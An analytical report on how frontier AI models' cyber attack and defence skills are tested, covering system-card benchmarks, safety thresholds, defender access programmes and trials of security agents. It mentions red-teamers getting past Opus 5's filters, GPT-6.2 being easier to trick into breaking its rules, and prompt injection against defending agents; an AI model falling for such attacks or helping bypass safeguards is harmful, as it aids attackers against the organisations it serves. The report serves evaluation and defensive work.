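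Attack tests are a sensible way to find out whether a model is dangerous. Developers also use test results to decide who gets access, improve their models and support claims about products, and attack tests are less useful for these purposes.

### Four uses and the tests they need

| Use | Test it needs | Costliest mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a model crosses a danger threshold | Attacks on well-protected systems, with filters off and a large budget | Underestimating the model |
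| Deciding who gets access | Attack tests with filters on, and a comparison of defenders with and without the model | Helping attackers, or withholding a tool that defenders need |
| Guiding development | A repeatable test scored in stages, with some scenarios kept for a final check | Raising the score without improving the skill |
| Supporting a product claim | The product as sold, on realistic logs, compared with customers' present tools or staff | Promising more than customers will get |

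A test for dangerous capabilities should give the model every advantage. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts or longer runs might reveal more capability.

Attack tests can still guide defensive work. OpenAI built Sandbox Bench from 22 pieces of software that resemble parts of its internal systems to learn where stronger protection would help most. GPT-6 Astra broke four of the five runtimes (software that executes other programs' code), five of the 14 programs that read files, and one of the three that control outgoing traffic. The older GPT-5.6 Sol broke one of the 22. The groups are small, but the results suggest that OpenAI should strengthen the runtimes first.

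### What the system cards report

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks | Yes | Yes |
| ExploitBench, internal version | The same with newer flaws | Yes | No |
| ExploitGym | Turn 869 known flaws into attacks | Yes | Yes |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in JavaScript engines | Yes | No |
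| SRE-Bench | Work out how compiled programs function | Yes | No |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software like OpenAI's own | Yes | No |
| OSS-Fuzz | Find and exploit flaws in open-source programs | No | Yes |
| Firefox 147 | Turn known browser crashes into attacks | No | Yes |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out attacks with many stages | Yes | Yes |
| FrontierCyber | Attack real software and devices | Yes | No |
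| Atomic Challenges | Perform single steps of an attack | Yes | No |
| Expert-supervised trials | Attack a browser and an operating system | Two trials | No |
| AISI's ranges | Take over a simulated network | No | Three ranges |

Three tests appear in both cards, so the cards include 16 different tests. Some of these measure skills that defenders also use. An analyst may need to take apart a malicious program, which is close to what SRE-Bench tests, and a developer has to find a flaw before repairing it. But a high score on these tests doesn't show that a model can tell an attacker from a travelling employee.

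After the two expert-supervised trials, OpenAI asked Astra to write patches for the flaws it had found, and OpenAI reported the findings to the software's maintainers. The card gives no score for those patches. The share that maintainers accepted without changes would have been useful evidence of defensive skill.

Even the tests that both developers ran are hard to compare. On ExploitBench, Astra scored 100% and Opus 5 scored 70%. The test divides each attack into 16 steps. OpenAI combined the steps completed across five attempts at each flaw and gave full marks if any attempt ended with the model running its own code. Anthropic combined three attempts chosen at random from five and prompted Opus 5 to keep trying when it stopped early. The two extra attempts would raise most models' scores.

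OpenAI also thinks memory may have inflated Astra's result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw from memory. The internal version of the test therefore uses flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ends. On what appears to be the same set, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 31.5% of attempts and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in 53.5%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). These figures count single attempts, so the drop from 100% to 31.5% doesn't show how much memory contributed. Memory could explain part of GPT-6.2's lead if its training data extends into the summer of 2026.

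CyScenarioBench scores are also hard to compare across cards. Astra averaged 59% over ten challenges that Irregular ran, while Opus 5 averaged 33.7% over nine that Anthropic ran. Comparisons within a card are safer. Irregular's figures imply about 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic reports 47.0% for Mythos 5 and 24.4% for Opus 4.8, both with their filters off.

Developers replace these tests when they become too easy for new models. OpenAI has retired three older attack tests, and Anthropic has dropped CyberGym. As a result, there are few unbroken series of scores that track a model family over several years, even for attack.

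### How the safety frameworks treat cyber skills

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which abilities require stronger safeguards. A model reaches Critical, the highest cyber level, if it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

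OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that tests and expert assessments could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. Because of that possibility, the company encrypted copies of the model, monitored its use of tools, and paused internal work that did not meet the new rules. By the release on 3 September, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold.

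Experts reach that conclusion by weighing different kinds of evidence, because the same card gives no pass marks for cyber skills. It does give them for biology, such as the 31% that a strong human expert would score on virology questions.

The two expert-supervised trials look like the strongest evidence. The supervisors could not give Astra ideas or steer its research. It had web access and could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. Astra broke a browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. It adapted its attack to the official version in another 12 hours. It also gained higher privileges on a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

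Irregular's FrontierCyber results point partly the other way. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but broke no fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. GPT-6.2 did not solve the hardest ones either, but OpenAI still rated it Critical. The two sets of results may be based on different standards for "hardened". A framework that relies on that word should list the protections a target must have. Otherwise, two careful testers can reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

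Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, plays a smaller part in its cyber decisions. The Opus 5 card applies the policy's thresholds to chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research, and assesses the risk that the model acts against its developers' intentions. It covers cyber skills in a separate chapter and sets no such threshold for them. Anthropic instead compared Opus 5 with its earlier models. Opus 5 was better at cyberattacks than Opus 4.8 and sometimes came close to Mythos 5, so Anthropic gave it safeguards similar to those of Claude Fable 5.

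Defensive benefit is not part of OpenAI's Critical threshold, and there is little reason to include it, since a model's value to defenders doesn't make it less dangerous when attackers use it. The benefit matters when developers choose safeguards. Anthropic blocks skills that it thinks help attackers more than defenders, and it allowed Opus 5 to search source code for flaws because software developers benefit from such searches. OpenAI's policy aims to prevent harm while permitting defensive work. Both companies weigh benefit against harm, but they estimate the benefit mostly by judgement.

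### Access programmes for defenders

Developers offer approved defenders models with fewer restrictions:

| Programme | What it offers | Published evidence of defensive value |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Cyber, also called Daybreak access (OpenAI) | Fewer refusals on authorised security work for verified people and organisations | How often the filters let defensive tasks go ahead |
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Claude Mythos Preview, for selected partners | Partners' accounts of flaws found in their own code |
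| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Exemptions from blocks, for example for vulnerability research | How often Opus 5's ordinary filters block defensive work |

OpenAI's evidence is the most detailed. Daybreak Blue, one form of its programme, raised the completion rate for finding, analysing and patching flaws to 100% for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. Astra's completion rate also rose from 2.4% to 92% for building trial attacks, which defenders may use to check whether a flaw is serious, and from 7.4% to 76.9% for authorised simulated attacks. Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced and unrestricted requests, which shows that Daybreak Blue still blocks most of them.

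OpenAI designed these tests to check that its safeguards permit useful work, so the 100% does not measure skill. A company choosing a repair tool would learn more from PatchBench, a deliberately difficult benchmark on which GPT-5.6 Sol's patches passed every automatic check in only 59% of tasks.

Project Glasswing has produced evidence from real code. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to vetted partners because its skills suit both attack and defence, according to *Section 3*, hugobowne's summary of the model's system card. Cloudflare's enthusiastic account and curl's single confirmed vulnerability are useful, but neither comes from a test with a comparison group, so they can't show how many of the same flaws the teams would have found with a model that anyone can buy.

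When deciding who gets access to a model, developers examine the risk from attackers more carefully than the benefit to defenders. Anthropic hired outside testers to get past Opus 5's filters. Trajectory Labs completed one of the harmful example tasks in roughly 100 hours of work, and 10a Labs completed none in about 16 hours. OpenAI had four private organisations try to bypass Astra's safeguards, and none found a method that met its criteria for a serious failure. Neither company's card describes a defensive trial that received comparable effort.

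Recent OpenAI releases show why both attack and defence skills need measuring. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model trained to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes. OpenAI first offered it to a small number of approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). Two weeks later, OpenAI put GPT-6.2 on general sale with comparable cyber skills, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*. The article concluded that banks must assume attackers now have the same tools as defenders.

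That conclusion is too simple, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 with tighter restrictions. What an ordinary attacker can do with the model depends on whether those restrictions work, and in early tests it was easier to trick into breaking its rules than GPT-6 Astra had been, which led OpenAI to adjust its refusals. The restrictions also hinder permitted security work, for which OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6.2 is less useful than GPT-6 Astra. Without a defensive score for both models, a customer can't tell whether that loss is trivial or a good reason to keep the older one.

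Anthropic also changed a release, delaying its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the delay could be extended if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A delay also keeps the model from defenders, so how much the model would help them matters here too.

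Programmes that require approval are most useful to defenders who apply before they need them. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator thezvi writes that, as he understands the reports, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude to respond to a break-in in 2026 and did not seek an exemption. He finds this baffling. The accounting firm should apply now, because the attacker will leave it only 25 minutes to respond.

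Phased access would let a developer measure the benefit of access with little extra effort. Suppose OpenAI approves 40 companies but can admit only 20 at first. If it chooses those 20 at random, the other 20 form a comparison group. After three months, it could compare how many flaws each group had repaired and how many repairs had broken something. If 14 of the first 20 companies had cleared their backlog, compared with 8 of the other 20, the difference would be 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 54. A convincing trial would probably need more companies, but even this one would be better evidence of defensive value than a completion rate.

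### Microsoft and the commercial test platforms

Microsoft has a more direct interest in defensive scores because it builds AI models into security products. It presents *CTI-REALM* as a way for teams to compare models before relying on them, and recommends human review before anyone uses the rules the models write. If the stage scores show that a model usually finds the right logs but writes overly broad rules, an engineer can focus that review on the rules.

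The results can also help teams choose settings and models. In all three generations of GPT-5 that Microsoft tested, medium reasoning scored higher than high reasoning, so a team could get better results for less money. The top three models' scores differ by less than the margin of error, so price and speed would be reasonable tiebreakers.

*CTI-REALM* can produce a shortlist of models, but Microsoft goes further and describes it as a way to prove that a model improves "detection coverage and analyst output". The benchmark involves no analysts, so supporting the claim about their output would require a trial with them. It also doesn't check whether a new rule catches anything that a company's existing rules miss. In its announcement, Microsoft doesn't name any product whose model it selected using the benchmark.

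Outside companies now sell tests, and developers use the results as evidence when they decide a model's safety level. Irregular supplies three of the 11 results in the Astra card. Its *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* says such results help put OpenAI's safety level in context. It describes the High level, one below Critical, as a cautious position that early warning signs can trigger.

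CyScenarioBench's networks already have several things a defensive test needs: realistic services, simulated employees who vary in how careful they are, and monitoring that responds to the attacker. Irregular could turn the benchmark into a defensive test by replacing the monitoring with an AI defender, recording which log entries the attacker caused, and penalising the defender for interrupting the employees.

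Hack The Box, whose training machines hosted the 23 matches between Claude agents, offers an evaluation aimed at buyers rather than developers. Help Net Security's *Hack The Box helps enterprises evaluate AI agents for cybersecurity roles* describes an edition of Hack The Box's AI Range that tests a company's own agent in a particular job. The company gets a score for the role, a pass or fail for each environment, and a record of how results change when it updates the agent. Hack The Box says AI laboratories, government customers and large cloud providers have already tested the platform.

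The platform also tests people who supervise agents. In the version for SOC analysts, the analyst reviews alerts with an AI assistant and has to notice errors in its reasoning. The scoring also considers whether the analyst knows when to let the agent continue. At the accounting firm, an analyst who overruled every isolation would remove most of the agent's value.

Hack The Box sells these appraisals, and the scoring system for human supervisors is proprietary. Before accepting a pass as evidence, the firm should ask how many of the alerts were harmless, how many separate incidents the score covers, and whether isolating a healthy machine lowers the score. It should also test its own analysts in the same environments.

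### What government institutes contribute

The UK's AISI has tracked AI cyber skills since 2023 and has made its tests harder as the models have improved. Developers give it early versions of their models to test. AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 at its own discretion, and Anthropic published the findings word for word. This gives the public an outside assessment, but AISI doesn't approve the model's release, and an early version may perform differently from the final one.

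One of AISI's three ranges in the Opus 5 card, Doing Life, resembles The Last Ones but has basic protections. Every machine runs anti-virus software, and the network disables outdated protocols and requires signed traffic. With 100 million tokens per attempt, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model. But Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 completed more steps on average. AISI concluded that models can follow a planted route through a small network with basic protections when nobody responds to the attack.

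Doing Life records the alerts that attackers set off, but nobody acts on them. AISI could turn those recordings into a test of alert investigation by adding normal activity and an answer key. It could then follow up the finding about "no active response" by running the same attack with an AI defender watching.

Some of AISI's other work comes closer to defence but doesn't score it. AISI searched its own cloud for configuration mistakes without an answer key to check the results against, and Zero Energy, the range that the National Cyber Security Centre helped review, measures whether a model can break in. In the US, DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge is the clearest example of a government body paying for measured defensive skill, because it gave more points for repairing vulnerabilities than for finding them.

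### Whether attack tests should come first

Developers have a strong reason to test attack first when they are deciding whether a model is dangerous. If a developer underestimates a model's ability to attack, thousands of companies could be harmed before it can withdraw the model, and it can never withdraw a model whose weights it has published. Underestimating the model's defensive skill delays a useful product. Developers also have to run the most important attack tests themselves or with trusted partners, because those tests require a model without filters. Anyone with ordinary access can run most defensive tests, as Microsoft, Alibaba and several universities have done.

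That division of labour works less well for decisions about access. An outsider can test a model only after its release, when the developer has already decided what to block, and usually only with the developer's filters in place. An outsider also can't test an approved-access version without approval, so the people who most need to know whether the exemption helps have to rely on the developer's evidence or apply without it.

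The second argument is that a developer can't weigh a model's benefit to defenders against its benefit to attackers if it has measured only one of them. Anthropic has different rules for searching source code and compiled programs, based on whether attackers or defenders benefit more from each. The distinction may well be right, but the block on searching compiled programs hurts companies like the accounting firm that have only the compiled version of their software. A defensive test that included such companies would show how much protection they lose because of the block.

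The two positions concern different decisions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Attack tests are enough to judge whether a model crosses a danger threshold. When deciding who may use the model and with which filters, a developer should also publish at least one defensive result with the ordinary filters and one with approved access.

Cost is a weak reason not to run both versions. The BOTS study allowed $2.10 per attempt and three attempts at each of 31 questions, so testing one version costs at most about $195, and testing both costs under $400, excluding the log servers and staff. BOTS has been public too long to be a good choice, and building a private replacement would cost far more, but developers already pay for private attack tests and could share a defensive one.

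## How far a score predicts the defence of a real organisation

Even if developers published defensive results, buyers would still have to predict how a model would do in their own organisations. Suppose an agent contained 16 of 20 staged attacks in a vendor's test. To expect the same success rate at the accounting firm, the owners have to make five assumptions: that new attacks will resemble the staged ones, that the firm's logs look like the test's, that old machines and absent managers won't hinder the agent, that the analysts will use it well, and that attackers won't adapt to it. If each assumption were slightly wrong, and each error removed a tenth of the agent's remaining successes, its success rate would fall from 80% to 47%.

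### SentinelLABS's objections to four benchmarks

SentinelLABS reviewed ExCyTIn-Bench, CyberSOCEval, CTIBench and CyberSecEval 3, an older Meta suite that mostly covers the risks of AI models. It mainly objects that all four treat security as a set of isolated questions. A real team works through a queue of partly related alerts with incomplete evidence to reduce the risk to the business. None of the four measures the time to detect, contain or repair an attack. SentinelLABS also criticises ExCyTIn-Bench's single fictional company with clean logs, scores from single runs without a margin of error, and the use of a vendor's models to judge its other models. It wants tests in which asking for more data carries a penalty and "I don't know, let me check" can be the best answer.

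An open-ended incident would be more realistic than the benchmarks' questions but much harder to score consistently. The CyberSOCEval researchers wanted to give developers a target and buyers a reliable way to compare models, and a multiple-choice format let them calculate exactly how well random guessing would do. Security Risk Advisors' *Examining the ExCYTIn-Bench Approach for Benchmarking AI Incident Response Capabilities* (2026) explains that ExCyTIn-Bench's graphs ensure every question has one definite answer. CTIBench's researchers thought that no existing benchmark covered the practical side of threat intelligence.

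The objection about outcomes is fair, although newer tests such as SecRespond and CyberArena score repairs or availability. Some of the other objections are weaker. SentinelLABS claims in its summary that all of today's benchmarks use models to evaluate models, but a program scores CyberSOCEval, and Llama models only drafted its questions. SentinelLABS also argues that general reasoning doesn't carry over to security, partly because the best score on ExCyTIn-Bench was 0.368, but general-purpose models have since reached 0.61.

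### Finding unknown flaws in real systems

Models can clearly find flaws that nobody has put in a test. AISI published a case study on 7 July 2026 in which its staff spent two weeks using several frontier models to search a staging copy of its research platform. The copy had the same defences as the live platform but no real data. The simulated attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's work. AISI compared three methods:

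- **Reading the source code.** This took the least effort to set up and produced the most reports rated "high" or "critical". Many described deliberate choices or problems that other parts of the system already prevented. Sorting them took so much of the experienced engineers' time that this became the most labour-intensive method.
- **Letting an agent probe the platform alone.** The agent looked for ways to reach data that a researcher shouldn't be able to read.
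- **Having a security researcher direct the model.** The researcher approved every action and followed up the most promising leads by hand.

The second and third methods both found a previously unknown flaw that let an ordinary user reach other users' data. Exploiting it took five steps, and AISI's engineers thought routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for under £150, and the whole project used less than £1,000 of tokens. But no second team searched the platform without AI, so the study can't show how many of the flaws people would have found on their own.

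The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a larger UK pilot. Over a month, teams from nine government organisations used frontier models to search public code and reported 407 findings. The tokens cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding, excluding staff time. Some findings were already known and under control. The centre says the teams fixed all the critical ones, but it doesn't say how many findings were serious. It also says that how the teams organised the work mattered more than which leading model they used. Security Risk Advisors makes a similar argument because GPT-4o scored higher on ExCyTIn-Bench with better scaffolds, although the highest-scoring scaffold relied on the answer key.

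*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares large US technology firms that got early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing with Chinese and Russian technology firms that didn't. The firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to the others. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds.

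The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell because firms disclosed more flaws, while the number exploited did not change. If firms disclose three times as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the share falls by two thirds. The study is therefore better evidence that access helped firms find flaws than that it prevented attacks. Anthropic also didn't choose the firms at random, so other differences between US firms and the rest could explain part of the increase in disclosures.

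There is less evidence that skill at investigating known attacks carries over to new ones. When Microsoft's researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on six attacks, its score fell on the two attacks left out of the training. *No One Architecture Fits All* (2026) notes that researchers almost always develop and test attacking and defending agents in a single environment, which makes it hard to tell whether an advantage would carry over to a network built differently.

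The same problem applies to log formats. ExCyTIn-Bench contains only Microsoft's logs, and ARENA found that two programs with equal detection rates performed differently once the format changed. A tester could measure this effect by recording one attack with two vendors' products and giving each model both sets of logs. Until someone does that for the products the accounting firm uses, the firm should test on an export of its own logs.

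### Missing logs and local knowledge

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent used in a working security operations centre at a large university. Two doctoral students worked there as junior analysts for about 14 months and built the agent, which investigates alerts and drafts reports. It ran mainly on GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open model, and could not change anything. In the last months of the study, six experienced analysts chose to use it on 108 tickets.

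The analysts reused at least some of the agent's text in 98 of the 108 reports but kept its verdict in only 72 (67%). Local knowledge explains many of the differences. The agent called 40 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from one rule about Cloudflare tunnels, which connect a private machine to the internet. The analysts knew that students often set up such tunnels, but the agent had no way to look that up. In 12 tickets, the agent's searches found nothing and an analyst had to supply details such as the device or its user. A benchmark with complete logs wouldn't reveal either problem.

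The analysts also deleted the agent's recommended action in 34 tickets. An agent that didn't need their approval might have carried out those actions.

The 67% measures agreement between the agent and the analyst rather than accuracy, because nobody independently established what had happened. If both dismissed a real attack, the study counted that as a match.

An accuracy score also wouldn't have predicted whether the analysts would use the agent. They tried it on only three tickets in the first four weeks. The researchers then added screenshots of the web pages and log searches behind each finding, so that analysts could check the evidence quickly. By the last four weeks, the analysts were using the agent on almost half of the SOC's tickets. Other changes and growing familiarity may have contributed to the increase, but the agent's investigations had stayed much the same.

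Banstola and colleagues estimate that the agent saved its three heaviest users 30–50% of their time, but the times for working without it are the analysts' own estimates. One of the three estimated that, without the agent, a routine ticket took 8 minutes and a complex one 20 to 30, but took a median of 20.6 minutes per ticket with it.

### Trials with and without AI

Random assignment avoids the problem of analysts choosing which tickets to give the agent. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails reported by employees as suspicious. The trial randomly divided 167 outside security analysts into three groups and gave each analyst 25 real emails, five of them malicious:

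- 52 analysts received the emails in random order, without AI.
- 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it considered malicious first.
- 59 received the emails in that same order but didn't know that an agent had sorted them.

The agent had judged all the original emails correctly, so the trial included false verdicts that reduced its precision and recall to 80%.

In Microsoft's product, the agent closes emails it classifies as harmless, so analysts review only the rest. Assuming analysts skip the closed emails, those with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without it if the agent made no mistakes, and 3.1 times as many under the trial's most pessimistic assumptions. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from not having to read the closed emails.

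Some of the agent's verdicts were planted errors that called a malicious email harmless. Analysts who saw these verdicts missed 46% of those emails, compared with 17% for analysts without AI. Bono concludes that there is little point in showing analysts the emails the agent calls harmless, but if no analyst reads them, none of the agent's misses will be caught.

When the agent's recall was 80%, analysts who used it found 70% of malicious emails, while those without it found 79%. Adjusting for experience narrows the gap to four points, which is not statistically significant. But the published p-value implies a 95% interval from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 7, so a substantial loss of protection is still possible.

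The payment scheme probably also made the agent's accuracy gain look larger. Analysts earned four points for correctly flagging a malicious email and one for correctly clearing a harmless one, so flagging earned more on average whenever the chance that an email was malicious was above 20%. This encouraged false alarms, and analysts without AI had more harmless emails to flag wrongly.

Other studies also found that AI saves time, but they provide weaker evidence:

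- The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) compared analysts with and without Dropzone AI, a commercial investigation product, on two simulated alerts. The group with AI was 45–61% faster and, according to the headline, 22–29% more accurate. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025) gives accuracies of 97% against 86% and 85% against 81%, which are relative gains of only 13% and 5%.
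- Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, found that companies resolved incidents about 30% faster three months after adopting Microsoft's Security Copilot, relative to a comparison group. The companies chose whether to adopt it, and the researchers say that unmeasured differences prevent a causal conclusion.

No one appears to have published a completed randomised trial of defenders using a 2026 frontier model. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned trial in which 60 freelance programmers will repair vulnerable code with and without AI, and hidden tests will check whether each repair works. The pilot had only eight participants. The main trial will use small models such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about the strongest models.

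### Attackers who adapt

A test score measures how well a defender does against the attackers that exist when the test is run. Once many companies use the same product, attackers can buy a copy and practise until they find something it misses, much as Canale's automated attacker often fooled a small Gemini model by trying again.

Attackers can also target the defending model. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) warns that defending agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. It also cites research on attackers who hide new flaws in apparent bug fixes. Automated defences detected only about 62% of these attacks, and defending cost roughly a thousand times as much as attacking.

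Short experiments can't show how a contest between attacker and defender develops over months. In *Bounded Reasoning*, 80 software and IT workers each defended a simulated network for 40 rounds against an automated attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The paper says the experiment is no substitute for a long study of a working security operations centre. A buyer could at least repeat its own test every few months, with an attacker that has had time to practise against the current product.

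### Whether AI is better at attack than at defence

Jacobs reports that frontier models excel at exploiting flaws but can't defend against attacks without significant help. This claim rests on success rates measured in different units. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged about 4% of malicious records in the benchmark of Chona and colleagues and completed about 31% of the attack steps in AISI's range The Last Ones, which makes it look much better at attack. But Simbian gave it a coverage score of 46% for the same kind of threat hunting, which makes it look better at defence. Neither comparison is valid, because the 4% is a share of records, the 46% is based on tactics and the 31% is a share of attack steps.

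*BountyBench* (2025) comes closer by testing agents on the same real-world systems. It sets three tasks: detecting a flaw, exploiting one and patching one. The *BountyBench* results, from agents given up to three attempts, include these:

| Agent | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with o3 | 47.5% | 90% |
| Codex CLI with o4-mini | 32.5% | 90% |
| Claude Code | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Researchers' own scaffold, various models | 17.5–67.5% | 25–60% |

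The three coding agents look much better at defence than at attack, while the agents in the researchers' own scaffold are more balanced. Coding agents are built to edit programs, which may help them more with patching than with exploitation. The best detection score was only 12.5%, from Codex CLI with o3, so an agent that had to find the flaws first would be much less successful at patching or exploiting them.

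Results from contests between agents are also mixed. Balassone and colleagues found that defenders' advantage disappeared once patches also had to preserve availability. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* concludes that defending agents reduced attackers' success from 41–100% to 0–55%. However, the 0–55% figure excludes alias2-mini's result on the company network, where the attacker took as many machines as it did with no defender.

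A matched comparison would need four things:

- The same systems and flaws for both sides, including attacks such as stolen passwords that no patch can fix.
- Equal time, budgets and effort spent on each side's scaffold, with realistic differences in what each side knows.
- One unit for the outcome, such as money lost, that includes the cost of interrupted work.
- Human attackers and defenders, to show how much AI changes the result.

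Suppose an attack costs a company an average of £100,000 when both the attackers and defenders are human. If the loss rises to £160,000 when AI replaces only the attackers and falls to £70,000 when AI replaces only the defenders, AI helps attackers more on that network. A fourth set of runs, with AI on both sides, would show whether the two effects are additive.

No published study seems to meet all four conditions. Existing results support narrower claims, for example that some coding agents patch flaws more often than they exploit them. They don't show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes many open questions about how to steer the balance towards safety.

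### Attacks that never happened

Real organisations could in principle test whether an agent protects them by counting intrusions before and after they adopt it, but there are few intrusions to count when prevention works. Suppose one in ten firms like the accounting firm suffers a serious intrusion each year, and an agent halves that risk. The firm would then have a 95% chance of avoiding a serious intrusion in a given year with the agent and a 90% chance without it, so its owners could learn almost nothing from one year without an intrusion. A one-year trial would need about 430 firms with the agent and 430 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

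The record also omits intrusions that nobody noticed. In AISI's cloud exercise, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one detected some of it. An organisation with only the basic system would have recorded no attack. The UK government pilot reported no evidence that anyone had exploited its 407 findings, which is reassuring but, for the same reason, does not prove that nobody had.

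Better detection can make an organisation look less safe. Suppose a company suffers ten intrusions a year and notices four. If an agent then prevents three of the ten and detects six of the remaining seven, the company will record six intrusions instead of four, although the true number has fallen from ten to seven.

Two independent searches of the same logs can give a rough estimate of how many intrusions both missed. Suppose one team finds 12 intrusions, another finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The first team found six of the second team's ten, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all intrusions, there were about 20 in total. Together the teams found 16, so both missed about four. This estimate is usually too low, because an attacker skilled enough to evade one team will often evade the other. Staging unannounced attacks on the real network avoids this problem, since the tester knows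 how many attacks there were, but it measures detection only for the kinds of attack the tester thought to stage.
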